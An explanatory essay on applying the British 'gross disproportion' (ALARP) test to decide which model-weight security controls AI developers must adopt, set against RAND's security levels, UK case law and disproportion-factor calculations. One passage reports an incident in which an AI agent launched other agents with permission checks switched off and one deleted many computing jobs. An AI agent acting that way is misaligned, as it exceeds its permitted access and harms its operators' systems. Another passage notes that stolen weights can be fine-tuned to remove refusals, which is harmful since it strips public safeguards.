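# Gross disproportion tests for deciding which model weight security controls are required

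## What weight theft is and which controls are in dispute

British health and safety law requires an employer to take a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. Lawyers and engineers call this comparison a gross disproportion test. The test is deliberately weighted towards safety, so an employer may have to pay for a measure that costs somewhat more than it is worth, and is excused only when the cost far exceeds the benefit. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) and the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) have long applied the test to factories, chemical plants and reactors.

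No regulator is known to apply the gross disproportion test to the theft of AI models, though the problem is a familiar one. A few companies hold files that could do great damage in the wrong hands, some of the controls that would protect those files are expensive, and nobody has settled how much expense is too much. Applying the test here means arguing by analogy from workplace and nuclear safety, and how well that analogy works depends on understanding what a thief would take.

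### Model weights and what a thief gains

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude, is mostly a very long list of numbers called weights. Software turns a user's text into numbers, combines them with the weights through many layers of multiplication and addition, and produces a probability for each possible next fragment of a word. The developer sets the weights by training the model on an enormous quantity of text. After each batch, an algorithm adjusts them slightly in the direction that would have improved the model's predictions. The finished weights determine what the model can do, and anyone who copies them can run it.

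*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by RAND, an American research institute that works largely on national security, is the standard work on protecting weights. It focuses on weights because everything expensive about a model goes into producing them, including the data, the algorithmic improvements and months of computing. It cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a finished model cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand word fragments. Newer models have long since overtaken those two, but the gap between training and running costs still matters because a thief pays only to run the model.

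To use stolen weights, a thief needs computing power and the model's architecture, meaning the arrangement of layers into which the weights fit. Keeping the architecture secret is a poor defence because many employees have to know it, an engineer can memorise it, and a thief may be able to work it out from the structure of the weights. However, the weights of a frontier model, one at or near the limit of what AI can currently do, fill terabytes of storage, so nobody can memorise them, and a defender has some chance of noticing when someone starts to move a file that size.

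"Theft" is a slightly misleading word, since the developer keeps its own copy of the weights and may notice nothing missing. The term also doesn't cover unauthorized use of a model that stays on the developer's systems, though people sometimes suppose it does. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary, describes an incident of this kind in April 2026 at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Contractors at data-labelling vendors obtained an API key, a credential for using a model over a network, which gave them access to a model called Mythos Preview for roughly two weeks. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, because the model was still running on systems under its control.

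If they had copied the weights, there would have been no key to cancel. A thief can duplicate the file for almost nothing and store it in any country. A court order binds only the holders someone can find, and no one can verify that every copy has been deleted. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. It cited a Meta model in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in early 2024. After a theft, a developer can do little more than train a better model and wait for the stolen one to become outdated, which does nothing about the harm in the meantime.

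The thief also gets the model without most of its safeguards, because most of them are not in the weights. When a customer uses a commercial model, separate programs called classifiers read the requests and answers and block the dangerous ones, and the developer keeps logs and bans accounts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes two models that have identical weights but different safeguards. Claude Fable 5.1 is available to the general public, while Claude Mythos 5.1, which has looser safeguards on biology and computer security, is available only to vetted users. A thief who stole the public model's weights would therefore have the restricted model too.

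Developers also train models to refuse certain requests, and that training is stored in the weights. But someone who holds the weights can remove the refusals, with a tiny fraction of the original effort, by training the model further on examples of it complying. A thief inside the research systems might not need to do this, since Anthropic notes that a "helpful-only" version without safeguards exists during training. A thief can also avoid monitoring. Anthropic wants to retain 30 days of traffic on its most capable models because an attack may become visible only across many requests, but a thief running the model on private machines sends Anthropic no requests.

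Unreleased models can be stolen too. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported in August that Anthropic was making heavy internal use of an unreleased model for coding and other work, and had no plans to offer it to outsiders. Customer-facing safeguards are irrelevant to such a model, and its security depends almost entirely on preventing theft of the weights.

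### RAND's five security levels

How secure model weights are depends on who is trying to steal them. RAND set out five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each defined by the most capable attacker that a developer at that level could probably stop. It drew on interviews with 32 experts, including people from government, the security industry and AI companies.

| Level | Attacker the level is meant to stop | Typical case |
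|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | A hobbyist trying known tricks |
| SL2 | Professionals acting opportunistically | A skilled hacker who makes a moderate effort, or attacks many targets at once |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | An organised criminal group, or a disgruntled employee |
| SL4 | Leading state agencies in their standard operations | An intelligence service for which the weights are one target among many |
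| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | A major power that wants these weights above almost anything else |

The steps between levels are far from equal. SL3 is meant to stop a gang, SL4 a government with its greater budget, legal cover and patience, and SL5 the same government when it makes the theft a top priority. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet protect a model connected to the internet against the most capable attackers, and that the missing measures might take about five years to develop and put in place. A company that also wanted to serve customers online therefore could not reach SL5 at that time, however much it spent.

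RAND was careful not to say which level a developer ought to reach. It wrote that this depends on what the model can do, whether those abilities threaten national security, and whether comparable abilities are already available elsewhere. It also acknowledged a lively debate about whether some models need securing at all. So the scale gives companies and governments a common way to describe a developer's level of security.

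### The position in December 2026

On 4 December 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that security reviews had found OpenAI and Anthropic highly vulnerable to hackers working for China and other states. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) says the newspaper's sources were two people familiar with the matter, who placed both companies at or just below SL3. Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council staff member who has examined the two companies' security, said on the record that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) also quotes Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, who said that the labs "should frankly be required to do a lot more".

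Anthropic disputed the description, saying that RAND had made the assessments without access to the company's internal systems. Reuters could not independently verify the newspaper's account.

The reply is partly fair. An outside assessor cannot give credit for controls that a company keeps secret, and security teams have good reasons to keep some of them secret. But the assessor cannot see failures either. In one example from Anthropic's own August risk report, an employee whose AI use was not monitored set an AI agent to work on a cluster holding very sensitive resources. Old instructions caused that agent to launch others with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of computing jobs, which led to the problem's discovery. No theft occurred, and Anthropic has since added controls that it thinks would very likely have stopped the incident. But no outsider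 could have marked the company down for that gap before Anthropic chose to publish it. Lack of access therefore makes the SL3 rating less certain, but not obviously too harsh.

The two sides hardly disagree on the larger matter. The weight security appendix to Anthropic's August report, published on August 14, sets out which attackers its protections are meant to stop. The protections follow Anthropic's own ASL-3 ("AI Safety Level 3") standard, which is separate from RAND's similarly named SL3. The standard covers cybercriminal groups, hacktivists and corporate espionage, but excludes sophisticated insiders and state attackers who use novel chains of zero-days. A zero-day is a software flaw that the maker does not yet know about and so has not fixed, and a chain combines several to get from an outer system to the target. Anthropic adds that no frontier developer, itself included, currently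 meets the higher bar of stopping these excluded attackers, though it is investing heavily to get there.

Before August, Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 Protections* had already described more than 100 security controls aimed primarily at sophisticated non-state attackers. An earlier version of the company's safety policy, quoted in the LessWrong post *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security*, specified in more detail which attackers were in scope. It included state programmes that used broad, untargeted techniques, as well as the company's own employees. It excluded attackers who would prepare specifically for this target, namely states using new methods and employees who were unusually skilled or had been recruited by a state.

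The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, found the scope unacceptable given what the company now holds, and wrote that the theft of its unreleased model would be "extremely bad". Anthropic itself expects protecting the weights to get harder, because new computing capacity is coming online at providers whose security varies and the models are improving faster than the defences. Its other precautions also make stealing the weights relatively more attractive, since tighter customer checks and defences against people who train rival models on Claude's outputs close off legitimate or semi-legitimate routes to its models. The labs are responding in part by trying to recruit people with intelligence backgrounds, as Constantin (2026) reported in November in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*.

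There are two gaps. The first, between the companies' current security and a full SL3, is small and contested, and closing it mostly means finishing work the companies already accept as theirs. The second runs from SL3 up to SL4 and SL5. Anthropic openly admits this gap, which is much harder to close because the measures that might close it interfere with how an AI company works.

### The three controls

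Three such measures come up repeatedly, and all of them restrict what the developer's own staff can do.

A two-person rule requires two authorised people for any sensitive action, such as copying the weights to another machine. Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* calls this "two-party control" and compares it to a vault that opens only when two people turn two keys.

An air-gapped cluster is a group of computers with no network connection to outside systems. Data can enter or leave only on physical media, so staff can train and study a model there but cannot serve it to customers over the internet.

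Limits on researcher access reduce the number of employees who can reach the weights. Other employees use interfaces that let them run the model and see its outputs but not read or copy the weights.

Some of these measures are closer to current practice than others. Anthropic already requires two-party authorisation for access to weights, so the dispute there is over how far to extend the rule and how strictly to enforce it. RAND listed cutting the number of people with access among its urgent priorities, most of which it thought a company could carry out within about a year. It listed completely isolated networks among the longer-term projects, to be started soon because they would take so long. Rosen told the *Financial Times* in December 2026 that the companies would need both isolation and tighter limits on staff access, which could also slow their research.

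Neuberger used the word "required", but neither RAND's scale nor Anthropic's statement of scope gives a rule for deciding which controls a developer must adopt, given the burden they impose. A developer could barely function with all three controls in their strictest form, but adopting none would leave its weights exposed to any determined thief.

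## What British law means by "reasonably practicable" and "gross disproportion"

British safety law's rule for deciding which precautions an employer must take dates from a 1949 case, *Edwards v National Coal Board*. A miner called Edwards died when part of an underground roadway collapsed, and his widow sued the Board, the state body that ran Britain's mines. The Coal Mines Act 1911 required a mine owner to make the roof and sides of every travelling road secure. CASCAIDr (2017) explains in its note on the case that this duty was absolute. An owner who breached it could escape liability only by proving that avoiding the breach had not been "reasonably practicable". The Board argued that propping every road in every mine would cost too much.

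The Court of Appeal therefore had to decide what the phrase meant, and regulators still quote Lord Justice Asquith's answer in *Edwards v National Coal Board*. The owner must weigh the amount of risk against the sacrifice, in money, time and trouble, needed to avert it. The owner has a defence only if it can show "a gross disproportion between them", with the risk insignificant compared to the sacrifice. The Board lost because it had not shown this.

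Unlike ordinary cost-benefit analysis, the test is weighted towards safety. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*, a guide for the regulator's own staff, explains that this is because the starting presumption is that the employer will adopt the measure. HSE gives two deliberately easy examples: spending £1 million is grossly disproportionate if it saves five workers from bruised knees, but obviously not if it prevents an explosion that could kill 150 people. HSE acknowledges that most real cases are harder and that no simple formula settles them.

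### The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974

The main British safety statute, the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, is built around the same phrase. Section 2(1) requires every employer to ensure, so far as is reasonably practicable, the health, safety and welfare of its employees. Section 3(1) requires the employer to run its business in a way that does not expose anyone else to risks to their health or safety. Engineers usually talk about reducing a risk to ALARP, "as low as reasonably practicable", and HSE treats the two expressions as interchangeable except in formal legal documents.

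Under section 40 of the Act, once a prosecutor shows that an employer exposed people to a risk, the employer must prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more. This burden is unusual for a defendant in a criminal case, and it means that missing evidence counts against the employer. A company that never worked out what a control would cost, or what it would prevent, has no evidence of how the two compare. The practical effect may be modest, though. In a 2011 UK Supreme Court case on an older factory statute with the same wording, Lord Dyson doubted that the burden of proof would decide many cases of that kind.

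The courts have held that the 1974 Act is concerned with real risks, not trivial or fanciful ones, and that it does not aim to eliminate all risk. But the duty applies even if nobody has been hurt. ONR's *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*, the nuclear regulator's guide for its inspectors, tells them to count any reasonably foreseeable possibility of harm. That includes risks from outside the business, provided the dutyholder (the party legally responsible for reducing the risk) can do something about them.

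An outside attacker fits that description fairly well, which makes the analogy with weight theft more plausible. A company that trains AI models in Britain already owes these duties as an employer for its offices and machine rooms. It is much less clear whether harm that a thief does with copied weights, perhaps months later and in another country, counts as a risk from the way the company runs its business. No court appears to have considered the question. Anyone who applies the test to model weights is therefore using the Act's reasoning without its legal force.

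### Practicable, best available, proportionate

Several similar phrases in British law mean quite different things. "Practicable" on its own is stricter than "reasonably practicable", because it requires people to take any precaution that is possible with the knowledge and equipment of the time, regardless of cost.

The House of Lords had to distinguish "reasonably practicable" from "practicable" in *Marshall v Gotham* (1954), a case the UK Supreme Court later discussed. A miner died in a roof fall caused by slickenside, an unusual geological condition that nobody knew how to detect in advance. His side argued that the two terms meant the same thing, so the owner should have propped every roof. The Lords disagreed. Lord Reid thought an owner must take a practicable precaution unless doing so would be unreasonable in all the circumstances. He cited four circumstances against the props: the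 danger was very rare, the trouble and expense would have been considerable, the props would have given nothing like complete protection, and they would have created a false sense of security. Lord Keith doubted that the proportion between risk and sacrifice could settle the matter alone.

So the court considered more than a ratio, and it counted a precaution's partial effect as a reason not to require it. This matters for weight security, where most controls stop only some thieves. The court also judged the owner by what anyone could have known just before the accident.

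"Best available techniques" is a standard from environmental law that nuclear sites must meet alongside ALARP. The two differ mainly in which effects count. The UK government's *Ways of Working* (2025), a set of principles for the nuclear industry, explains that an ALARP judgement counts only the risk and the sacrifice belonging to the dutyholder's own business, while a judgement about best available techniques can also include wider social, economic and environmental effects. Neither best available techniques nor the gross disproportion test requires the best that money can buy. ONR tells inspectors that best practice may go beyond what the law requires, and HSE warns its staff that a standard does not become compulsory because a few employers have adopted it.

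British law already uses the phrase "appropriate and proportionate" for computer security, which makes it the phrase closest to the subject of model weights. The Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018 require operators of essential services, such as electricity and water companies, to take appropriate and proportionate measures to manage risks to their systems. This wording contains no presumption in favour of taking a measure.

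Suppose a control costs £1.5 million and prevents harm valued at £1 million. A duty to do whatever is practicable requires the control, and would still require it if it cost £50 million. A duty to do what is reasonably practicable probably requires it too, because a cost 1.5 times the benefit is hard to call grossly disproportionate. A duty to take proportionate measures probably doesn't require it, because the cost exceeds the benefit.

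ONR does not consider whether a dutyholder can afford a measure, and it holds all dutyholders to the same standard regardless of size or resources. A wealthy company therefore need not take a grossly disproportionate measure merely because it can pay for it. ONR does accept that problems with prioritising work, or with having the means to carry it out, can sometimes count as "time" or "trouble". Even so, by analogy, an AI start-up with dangerous weights could not use the expense of security to justify a lower standard than its larger rivals must meet.

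### Risks that nobody should run

A company could take every reasonably practicable precaution and still leave people facing a very high risk. British regulators address this with a separate concept, the tolerability of risk, which dates from the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. In 1987 the inquiry's inspector, Sir Frank Layfield, recommended that HSE publish guidelines on how much risk people should have to live with. HSE did so for nuclear power, and in 2001 extended the framework to all industries in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*. The framework divides risks into three regions, with rough boundaries based on a person's chance of being killed in a given year.

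| Region | Yearly risk of death | Regulator's approach |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable, or intolerable | Above about 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for the public | Expects urgent action and may stop the activity |
| Tolerable if ALARP | Between the other two regions | Expects every reasonably practicable measure |
| Broadly acceptable | Below about 1 in a million | Does not usually press for more |

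These regions are regulatory policy, but the duty to reduce risk to ALARP is law and applies in all three. ONR explains that a risk can therefore remain unacceptable even though the dutyholder has met its legal duty, because nothing further is reasonably practicable. A dutyholder can also be in breach when the risk is broadly acceptable, because it has left some cheap improvement undone, though ONR would normally spend its time elsewhere.

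The unacceptable region would matter a good deal for frontier AI. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet protect an internet-connected model against the most capable states. If no control can provide that protection at any price, the gross disproportion test cannot require it. The tolerability framework still leaves open whether the company should hold such a model at all, or at least in that form.

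However, these boundaries are hard to apply to stolen weights because they mostly describe the risk to one individual from a continuing activity, while the worry about stolen weights is a single event that hurts many people. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* proposes treating an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its likelihood exceeds 1 in 5,000 a year. HSE intended that limit for major industrial sites, and no regulator has set a similar one for the theft of an AI model.

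### The Supreme Court's doubt

The most serious legal challenge to gross disproportion came from a case about noise in knitwear factories. Mrs Baker's hearing suffered after she worked in noise of about 86 decibels, below the limit of 90 set by a 1972 government code of practice. She sued under the Factories Act 1961, which required employers to keep workplaces safe so far as was reasonably practicable. She won in the Court of Appeal, where Lady Justice Smith held that an employer may refuse a precaution only where there is "at least a substantial disproportion" between the burden of the precaution and the risk.

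The UK Supreme Court reversed that decision by three votes to two in *Baker v Quantum Clothing* (2011). In paragraph 84, Lord Mance called Lady Justice Smith's requirement "an unjustified gloss on statutory wording". He wrote that the statute requires the employer simply to show that it did all that was reasonably practicable.

Lord Mance was objecting to the word "substantial" in this passage, but it is often misreported as a comment on "gross disproportion". The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025) and Nail's *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk* (2025) both present it that way. The misreading is understandable, since anyone who thinks "substantial" is too strict must think the same of "gross". In *Factory fit*, a lawyer's commentary on the case, O'Leary reads the majority as requiring some disproportion but not gross disproportion, and the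 two dissenting judges as requiring gross disproportion.

The passage does not bind later courts, because a decision binds only on the points the court needs to decide the case, and this was not one of them. The majority had found that the factories were "safe" by the standards of the time, so the employers did not need the defence. Lord Mance wrote that the correctness of the lower court's approach to reasonable practicability did not strictly arise, and Lord Dyson agreed. The case also concerned the 1961 Act, although the key words are the same. A future court could well find Lord Mance persuasive, but for now *Edwards* stands, and the October 2025 edition of ONR's guide still cited it as the basis of the usual test.

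*Baker* also shows that knowing more about a danger can raise the standard an employer must meet, although being wealthier does not. In deciding negligence, the court let the average employer rely on the official 90-decibel limit until the end of the 1980s. Two larger firms, Meridian and Pretty Polly, understood by early 1983 that lower noise levels were damaging some workers' hearing, and the court held them liable from 1985. O'Leary complains that this treats a conscientious employer worse than one that never looks into the risk. The complaint is fair, and it would apply with some force to AI developers, who study the dangers of their own models more closely than almost anyone and publish much of what they find.

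### The proposal to replace the test

In 2025 the government asked the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce, led by the economist John Fingleton, to find out why nuclear projects in Britain were so slow and expensive. Its review, published that November, made 47 recommendations and put part of the blame on how the industry and its regulators apply ALARP. The taskforce thought they had come to focus on "as low as" and neglect "reasonably practicable".

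The taskforce's best evidence concerns radiation. ONR took the broadly acceptable risk of death, one in a million a year, and divided it by the standard estimate that each sievert of radiation raises a person's risk of fatal cancer by 5 percentage points. This gave a target of 0.02 millisieverts a year for people living near a nuclear site. The average person in Britain already receives about 2.7 millisieverts a year, nearly all of it from natural sources and medical procedures, so the target is less than a hundredth of normal exposure. The taskforce also described a reactor design to which the developer added expensive air filters that reduced the dose by one ten-thousandth of the legal limit.

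Recommendation 8 would abolish the gross disproportion test. The question would become whether a measure is proportionate, in light of six factors:

- the nature of the hazard
- how likely it is
- how badly it could hurt people, and how many
- the cost, time and difficulty of the measure
- relevant policy guidance from ministers or regulators
- whether the measure might prevent a desirable activity

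The taskforce argued that the case law is inconsistent, that other countries do not use gross disproportion, and that the law needs to be clear if companies are to use cost-benefit analysis more. Nail writes that Burges Salmon, the law firm that published his article, had proposed substantively the same test in its own submission.

For AI, the sixth factor would make the biggest difference. At present the sacrifice includes the dutyholder's own costs, including lost profit, but not benefits lost to the rest of society. ONR does not consider itself able to weigh national concerns such as decarbonisation or "keeping the lights on". Under the proposed test, an AI developer could argue that isolating a cluster would delay medical research, and the regulator would have to take that argument seriously.

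### The case for keeping it

The taskforce's own examples are a pretty good argument against Recommendation 8. In one, ONR inspectors questioned the position of a reactor's spent fuel pool and suggested alternatives, one of which needed a structure 230 metres long. The taskforce called the suggestions "grossly disproportionate". If so, the existing test already ruled them out, and ONR did eventually accept the original design. The taskforce also praised the Atomic Weapons Establishment for saving about £94 million, under the present law, by pressing for a proportionate approach to earthquake protection. These cases suggest that people apply the test badly, and the same cautious people would apply a new one.

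Another reason to want a margin in favour of safety is that the company knows far more than the regulator about what a measure would cost, and benefits from a high figure. ONR warns its inspectors to check that dutyholders have not inflated the sacrifice, and notes that many inputs on both sides of the comparison are uncertain. If a measure is worth somewhat more than the company estimates, a test that weighs cost and benefit equally leaves other people to bear the difference. Economists make similar arguments.

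The six factors may not bring much clarity either. The recommendation assigns them no weights, so two honest inspectors could consider all six and disagree. "Gross disproportion" is also vague, but it at least makes clear that close cases should be decided in favour of requiring the safety measure.

Policy Brief's *UK Civil-Military Nuclear Policy* (2026), by Andy Stirling and Phil Johnstone of the University of Sussex, argues that the government's drive to deregulate nuclear power rests on assumption, downplays safety risks and denies that there are trade-offs. The paper criticises the whole programme rather than defending this particular test, but its point about trade-offs applies here. If a new test excuses companies from measures they must now take, it lowers protection to some degree, though the saving may be worth it.

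### The law in December 2026

As its first step, the government published *Ways of Working* in November 2025, two days after the taskforce's review. The document sets out one overarching principle and nine supporting ones, under which the industry and its regulators should talk early, be flexible about how a company demonstrates ALARP, respect previous decisions, and agree when "enough evidence is enough". It did not change the law, and it states that the principles introduce no new requirements.

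The UK government published its full reply, *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), on 13 March 2026. Ministers promised to consult by the summer on new regulations under section 15 of the 1974 Act, the general power to make health and safety regulations, and to finalise any changes before the end of the year. The reply is ambiguous about what the regulations would do. In the main text, ministers promised to define "grossly disproportionate", which suggests that the test would survive. In the annex, they promised to clarify the definition of "proportionality", taking Recommendation 8 into account, which might mean replacing the test. They also said that the changes must not reduce protection for workers or the public, which is hard to reconcile with replacing the test outright. They did not change HSE's tolerability framework, and appointed a panel to examine only how the nuclear sector applies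 it.

The scope of any change is also uncertain. In a statement to the UK Parliament, a minister spoke of clarifying proportionality "in nuclear", but the barristers at 39 Essex Chambers think Recommendation 8 could affect every high-hazard industry under the Act. 39 Essex Chambers' *The Nuclear Regulation Bill* (2026) also notes that the King's Speech in May announced a bill to carry out the reforms but revealed very little about its contents.

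Progress since then has been slow. Wangmo's *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (2026) reported in September that the Centre for British Progress had found significant progress on only 10 of the 47 recommendations, with the promised definitions of risk more than 90 days late. ONR has moved faster on its own guidance. It consulted over the summer on its Safety Assessment Principles and expected to publish the final version in December, according to nuclear-news' *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles for future* (2026). But guidance for inspectors cannot change a duty that Parliament has imposed. World Nuclear News' *UK nuclear regulators set out plans to implement reforms* (2026) and, in late November, Bradstock's *UK Races to Rewrite Nuclear Rules by 2027* (2026) both gave the end of 2027 as the programme's expected completion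 date.

There is no public sign that the section 15 consultation has opened or that ministers have made the regulations, so at the start of December 2026 British regulators still apply the gross disproportion test. A switch to proportionality would matter most for controls that cost somewhat more than they are worth, since either test would require controls that are clearly worth their cost and reject those that cost far more than they are worth. How many controls fall in between depends on how large a disproportion has to be before it is gross, and ONR acknowledges that there is no definitive legal guidance on this.

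## How a disproportion factor is used to accept or reject a measure

A company can put a number on "gross" by dividing the cost of a measure by the value of the harm it would prevent. It then compares the result with a limit called the disproportion factor, or D, and may refuse the measure only if

cost ÷ benefit > D

HSE gave the rule this form in a checklist for its inspectors. A July 2004 draft is available as *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004) from UKOPA, the trade association for companies that run onshore pipelines in Britain. The benefit is the expected harm that the measure removes, which is the reduction in the probability of an accident multiplied by the money value of the damage.

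If the disproportion factor, D, is 1, the test is ordinary cost-benefit analysis, and a company can refuse any measure that costs more than it is worth. If D is 10, the company may have to spend up to £10 million to prevent £1 million of expected harm. The ratio of cost to benefit is calculated, but someone has to judge separately what D should be, and most of the difficulty is in making that judgement.

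### Where 2, 3 and 10 come from

The best-known values of D go back to the Sizewell B inquiry of the 1980s. ONR attributes them to John Locke, a former Director General of HSE, who suggested a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers, about 2 for low risks to the public, and around 10 for high risks to the public. In its principles for cost-benefit analysis, HSE traces the same numbers to its own 1987 submission to the inquiry and calls them rules of thumb.

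Disproportion factors have no legal force, and HSE says it has no algorithm for deciding when a disproportion is gross. ONR calls the test "primarily a qualitative one". An inspector who uses a factor of 10 is therefore following regulatory practice, and a court could disagree.

The disproportion factor, D, depends on how much risk people face before the company acts. Suppose two chemical plants could each install a £500,000 alarm that would prevent £100,000 of expected harm. The ratio of cost to benefit is 5 in both cases. The first plant's neighbours already face a risk close to the unacceptable region, so D is about 10 and the plant's operator must install the alarm. The second plant's neighbours face a very low risk, so D is about 2 and its operator need not install it.

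Arithmetically, this counts the risk twice, since probability and severity are already part of the benefit, but the double counting has some support in case law. In *Edwards*, the Court of Appeal said that the greater the risk, the less weight cost should carry.

HSE's guidance has been less clear about whether 10 is a minimum or a maximum for the worst risks. HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, a circular for inspectors of hazardous installations, set a minimum D of 1, or possibly 2, for risks close to broadly acceptable, and of 10 for risks on the boundary with unacceptable ones. Inspectors were to use professional judgement for risks in between. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covered sites under the Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations, gave 10 as a suggested upper value and described the way the factor rises with risk as "still unclear".

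HSE has since withdrawn both circulars, SPC/Permissioning/39 and SPC/Permissioning/37. It had already withdrawn the two they replaced, SPC/Permissioning/09 and SPC/Perm/12. The web pages for the later pair, last updated on 30 January 2026, list no replacement. Inspectors have lost the most explicit advice on how D should vary, but they still have the Sizewell factors, which ONR repeated in October 2025.

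Industry has mostly settled on a disproportion factor of 10. UKOPA's *Application of Cost Benefit Analysis to Demonstrate ALARP* (2026) recommends this value to pipeline operators that have not established their own. It also reports that the regulator in the Republic of Ireland requires a factor of at least 2 and expects a robust justification for anything below 10.

Nobody has decided where the theft of model weights would fall on this scale. The harm would be mostly to the public and could be very large, which is a fairly strong argument for a factor of 10 or more. But Locke suggested the Sizewell numbers for accidents at a nuclear power station, and weight theft is a crime.

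### The steps of the calculation

The analyst first estimates how likely the accident is with and without a particular measure. Rushton, an HSE specialist inspector, notes in the talk *The application of ALARP and Cost benefit Analysis* (2006) that the simplest approach is to assume the measure eliminates the risk. This assumes the largest possible benefit, so if the cost is grossly disproportionate even then, there is little point in refining the estimate.

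The analyst next puts a money value on the deaths, injuries and other damage avoided. For deaths, HSE uses a figure from the appraisal of road schemes. It was about £1 million in 2001, and UKOPA's 2026 guide raises it to £2.5 million to account for inflation. The figure represents what people will pay for small reductions in risk that add up to one death avoided, not the price of any particular person's life.

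Costs and benefits rarely occur at the same time. A new safety system may need a large payment in its first year and a little maintenance each year after that, while its benefits are spread fairly evenly. Analysts therefore annualise both, dividing the total costs and total benefits over the life of the measure by the number of years.

Before adding up costs and benefits, analysts discount future amounts because people generally prefer to receive benefits early and pay costs late. HSE recommends the Treasury's rate of 3.5% a year for costs and an effective rate of 1.5% for health and safety benefits. The second rate is lower because HSE assumes that the value people place on safety rises by about 2% a year as they grow richer, which offsets most of the 3.5%. At these rates, £1 million in 25 years counts as about £423,000 today if it is a cost and about £689,000 if it is a safety benefit.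 HSE's *Cost-benefits detailed analysis*, on proposed changes to the rules for reporting accidents, uses the same rates.

Discounting makes much less difference over short periods. *Internal guidance on cost benefit analysis* (2016), from Britain's rail regulator, ORR, works through a scheme that prevents £0.98 million of harm a year for ten years. The benefits are £9.8 million before discounting and £9.04 million after it, and even at 3.5% they would be about £8.2 million. Because the scheme's discounted cost, £6.67 million, is less than the benefit, ORR would expect the railway to go ahead without applying D. A frontier model probably stays worth stealing for less than ten years, so discounting would matter little in most weight security calculations.

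Finally, the analyst divides cost by benefit and compares the ratio with D. The analyst then repeats the calculation with different values for the uncertain inputs, a step called sensitivity analysis that is often more important than the first result.

### HSE's explosion example

The 2004 checklist applies the method to a chemical plant where an explosion would kill 20 people, seriously injure 40 and slightly injure 200. The chance of the explosion is 1 in 100,000 a year, and the plant will run for 25 years. HSE asks how much the company could reasonably spend to eliminate the risk.

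| Harm | People | Value per person | Expected harm over 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 20 | £1,250,000 | £6,250 |
| Major injuries | 40 | £140,000 | £1,400 |
| Minor injuries | 200 | £11,000 | £550 |
| Total | | | £8,200 |

In HSE's example, an explosion would do £32.8 million of harm, but the chance of one in 25 years is about 1 in 4,000, so the expected harm is £8,200. HSE thinks a factor above 10 is unlikely here, and multiplies by 10 to get a spending limit of about £82,000. A company that wanted to use a smaller factor would have to justify it. The example leaves out discounting, which at 1.5% would lower the benefit of preventing the explosion to roughly £6,800 and the limit to £68,000.

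Many people will find £82,000 shockingly small for an accident that would kill 20 people. The sum is small because the probability of the accident is only 1 in 100,000, which multiplying by 10 does little to offset. HSE also counted only the casualties. ONR says the calculation should usually include cleanup costs and other social and economic damage when an accident affects people beyond the site.

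If the chance of the same explosion were 1 in 100 a year, the benefit of eliminating it would be £8.2 million and the spending limit would be £82 million. This difference matters when AI developers describe weight theft as a low-probability, high-consequence event like a reactor accident. The consequences may be comparable, but security reviewers who place the leading companies at or below SL3 imply that the chance of theft is higher than 1 in 100,000 a year.

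Even with a large disproportion factor (D), most of the measures engineers propose fail the test. Rushton estimated that perhaps one in ten plausible proposals for reducing risk at a hazardous site would pass. These proposals went beyond good practice, so the sites presumably already had the obvious precautions.

### When the ratio is close to the limit

UKOPA's 2026 guide uses four invented examples, all with a D of 10, to show how the factor works in less clear-cut cases. Two concern a gas pipeline in a suburb, where the operator could patrol the route more often or lay protective slabs over the pipe. The other two concern a pipeline in the countryside, where the operator could lay slabs or install a new section of thicker pipe.

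| Measure | Cost per year | Deaths or grave injuries prevented per year | Cost ÷ benefit | UKOPA's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suburb: slabs | £3,125 | 0.000364 | 3.4 | Not grossly disproportionate |
| Suburb: extra patrols | £2,700 | 0.000264 | 4.1 | Not grossly disproportionate |
| Countryside: slabs | £9,375 | 0.000370 | 10.1 | Borderline |
| Countryside: thicker pipe | £25,000 | 0.000401 | 24.9 | Grossly disproportionate |

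Both suburban measures cost several times what they are worth, but the operator cannot refuse them both and still claim that the risk is ALARP. UKOPA leaves open whether the operator should adopt one or combine them. Whether a combination is required is not obvious, because the first measure adopted leaves less risk for the second to remove.

UKOPA describes its capital costs as discounted over 40 years, but it only divides them by 40. Discounting properly, at a constant 3.5% for costs and 1.5% for benefits, raises the ratio for the suburban slabs from 3.4 to about 4.6, and for the rural slabs from 10.1 to about 13.6, which is no longer borderline. These ratios rise because the operator pays for the slabs at the start, so discounting reduces their future benefits but not their cost. The ratio for the extra patrols falls from 4.1 to about 2.9, because the operator pays for them year by year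 and discounting reduces those costs more than the benefits. The patrols therefore replace the slabs as the better suburban option.

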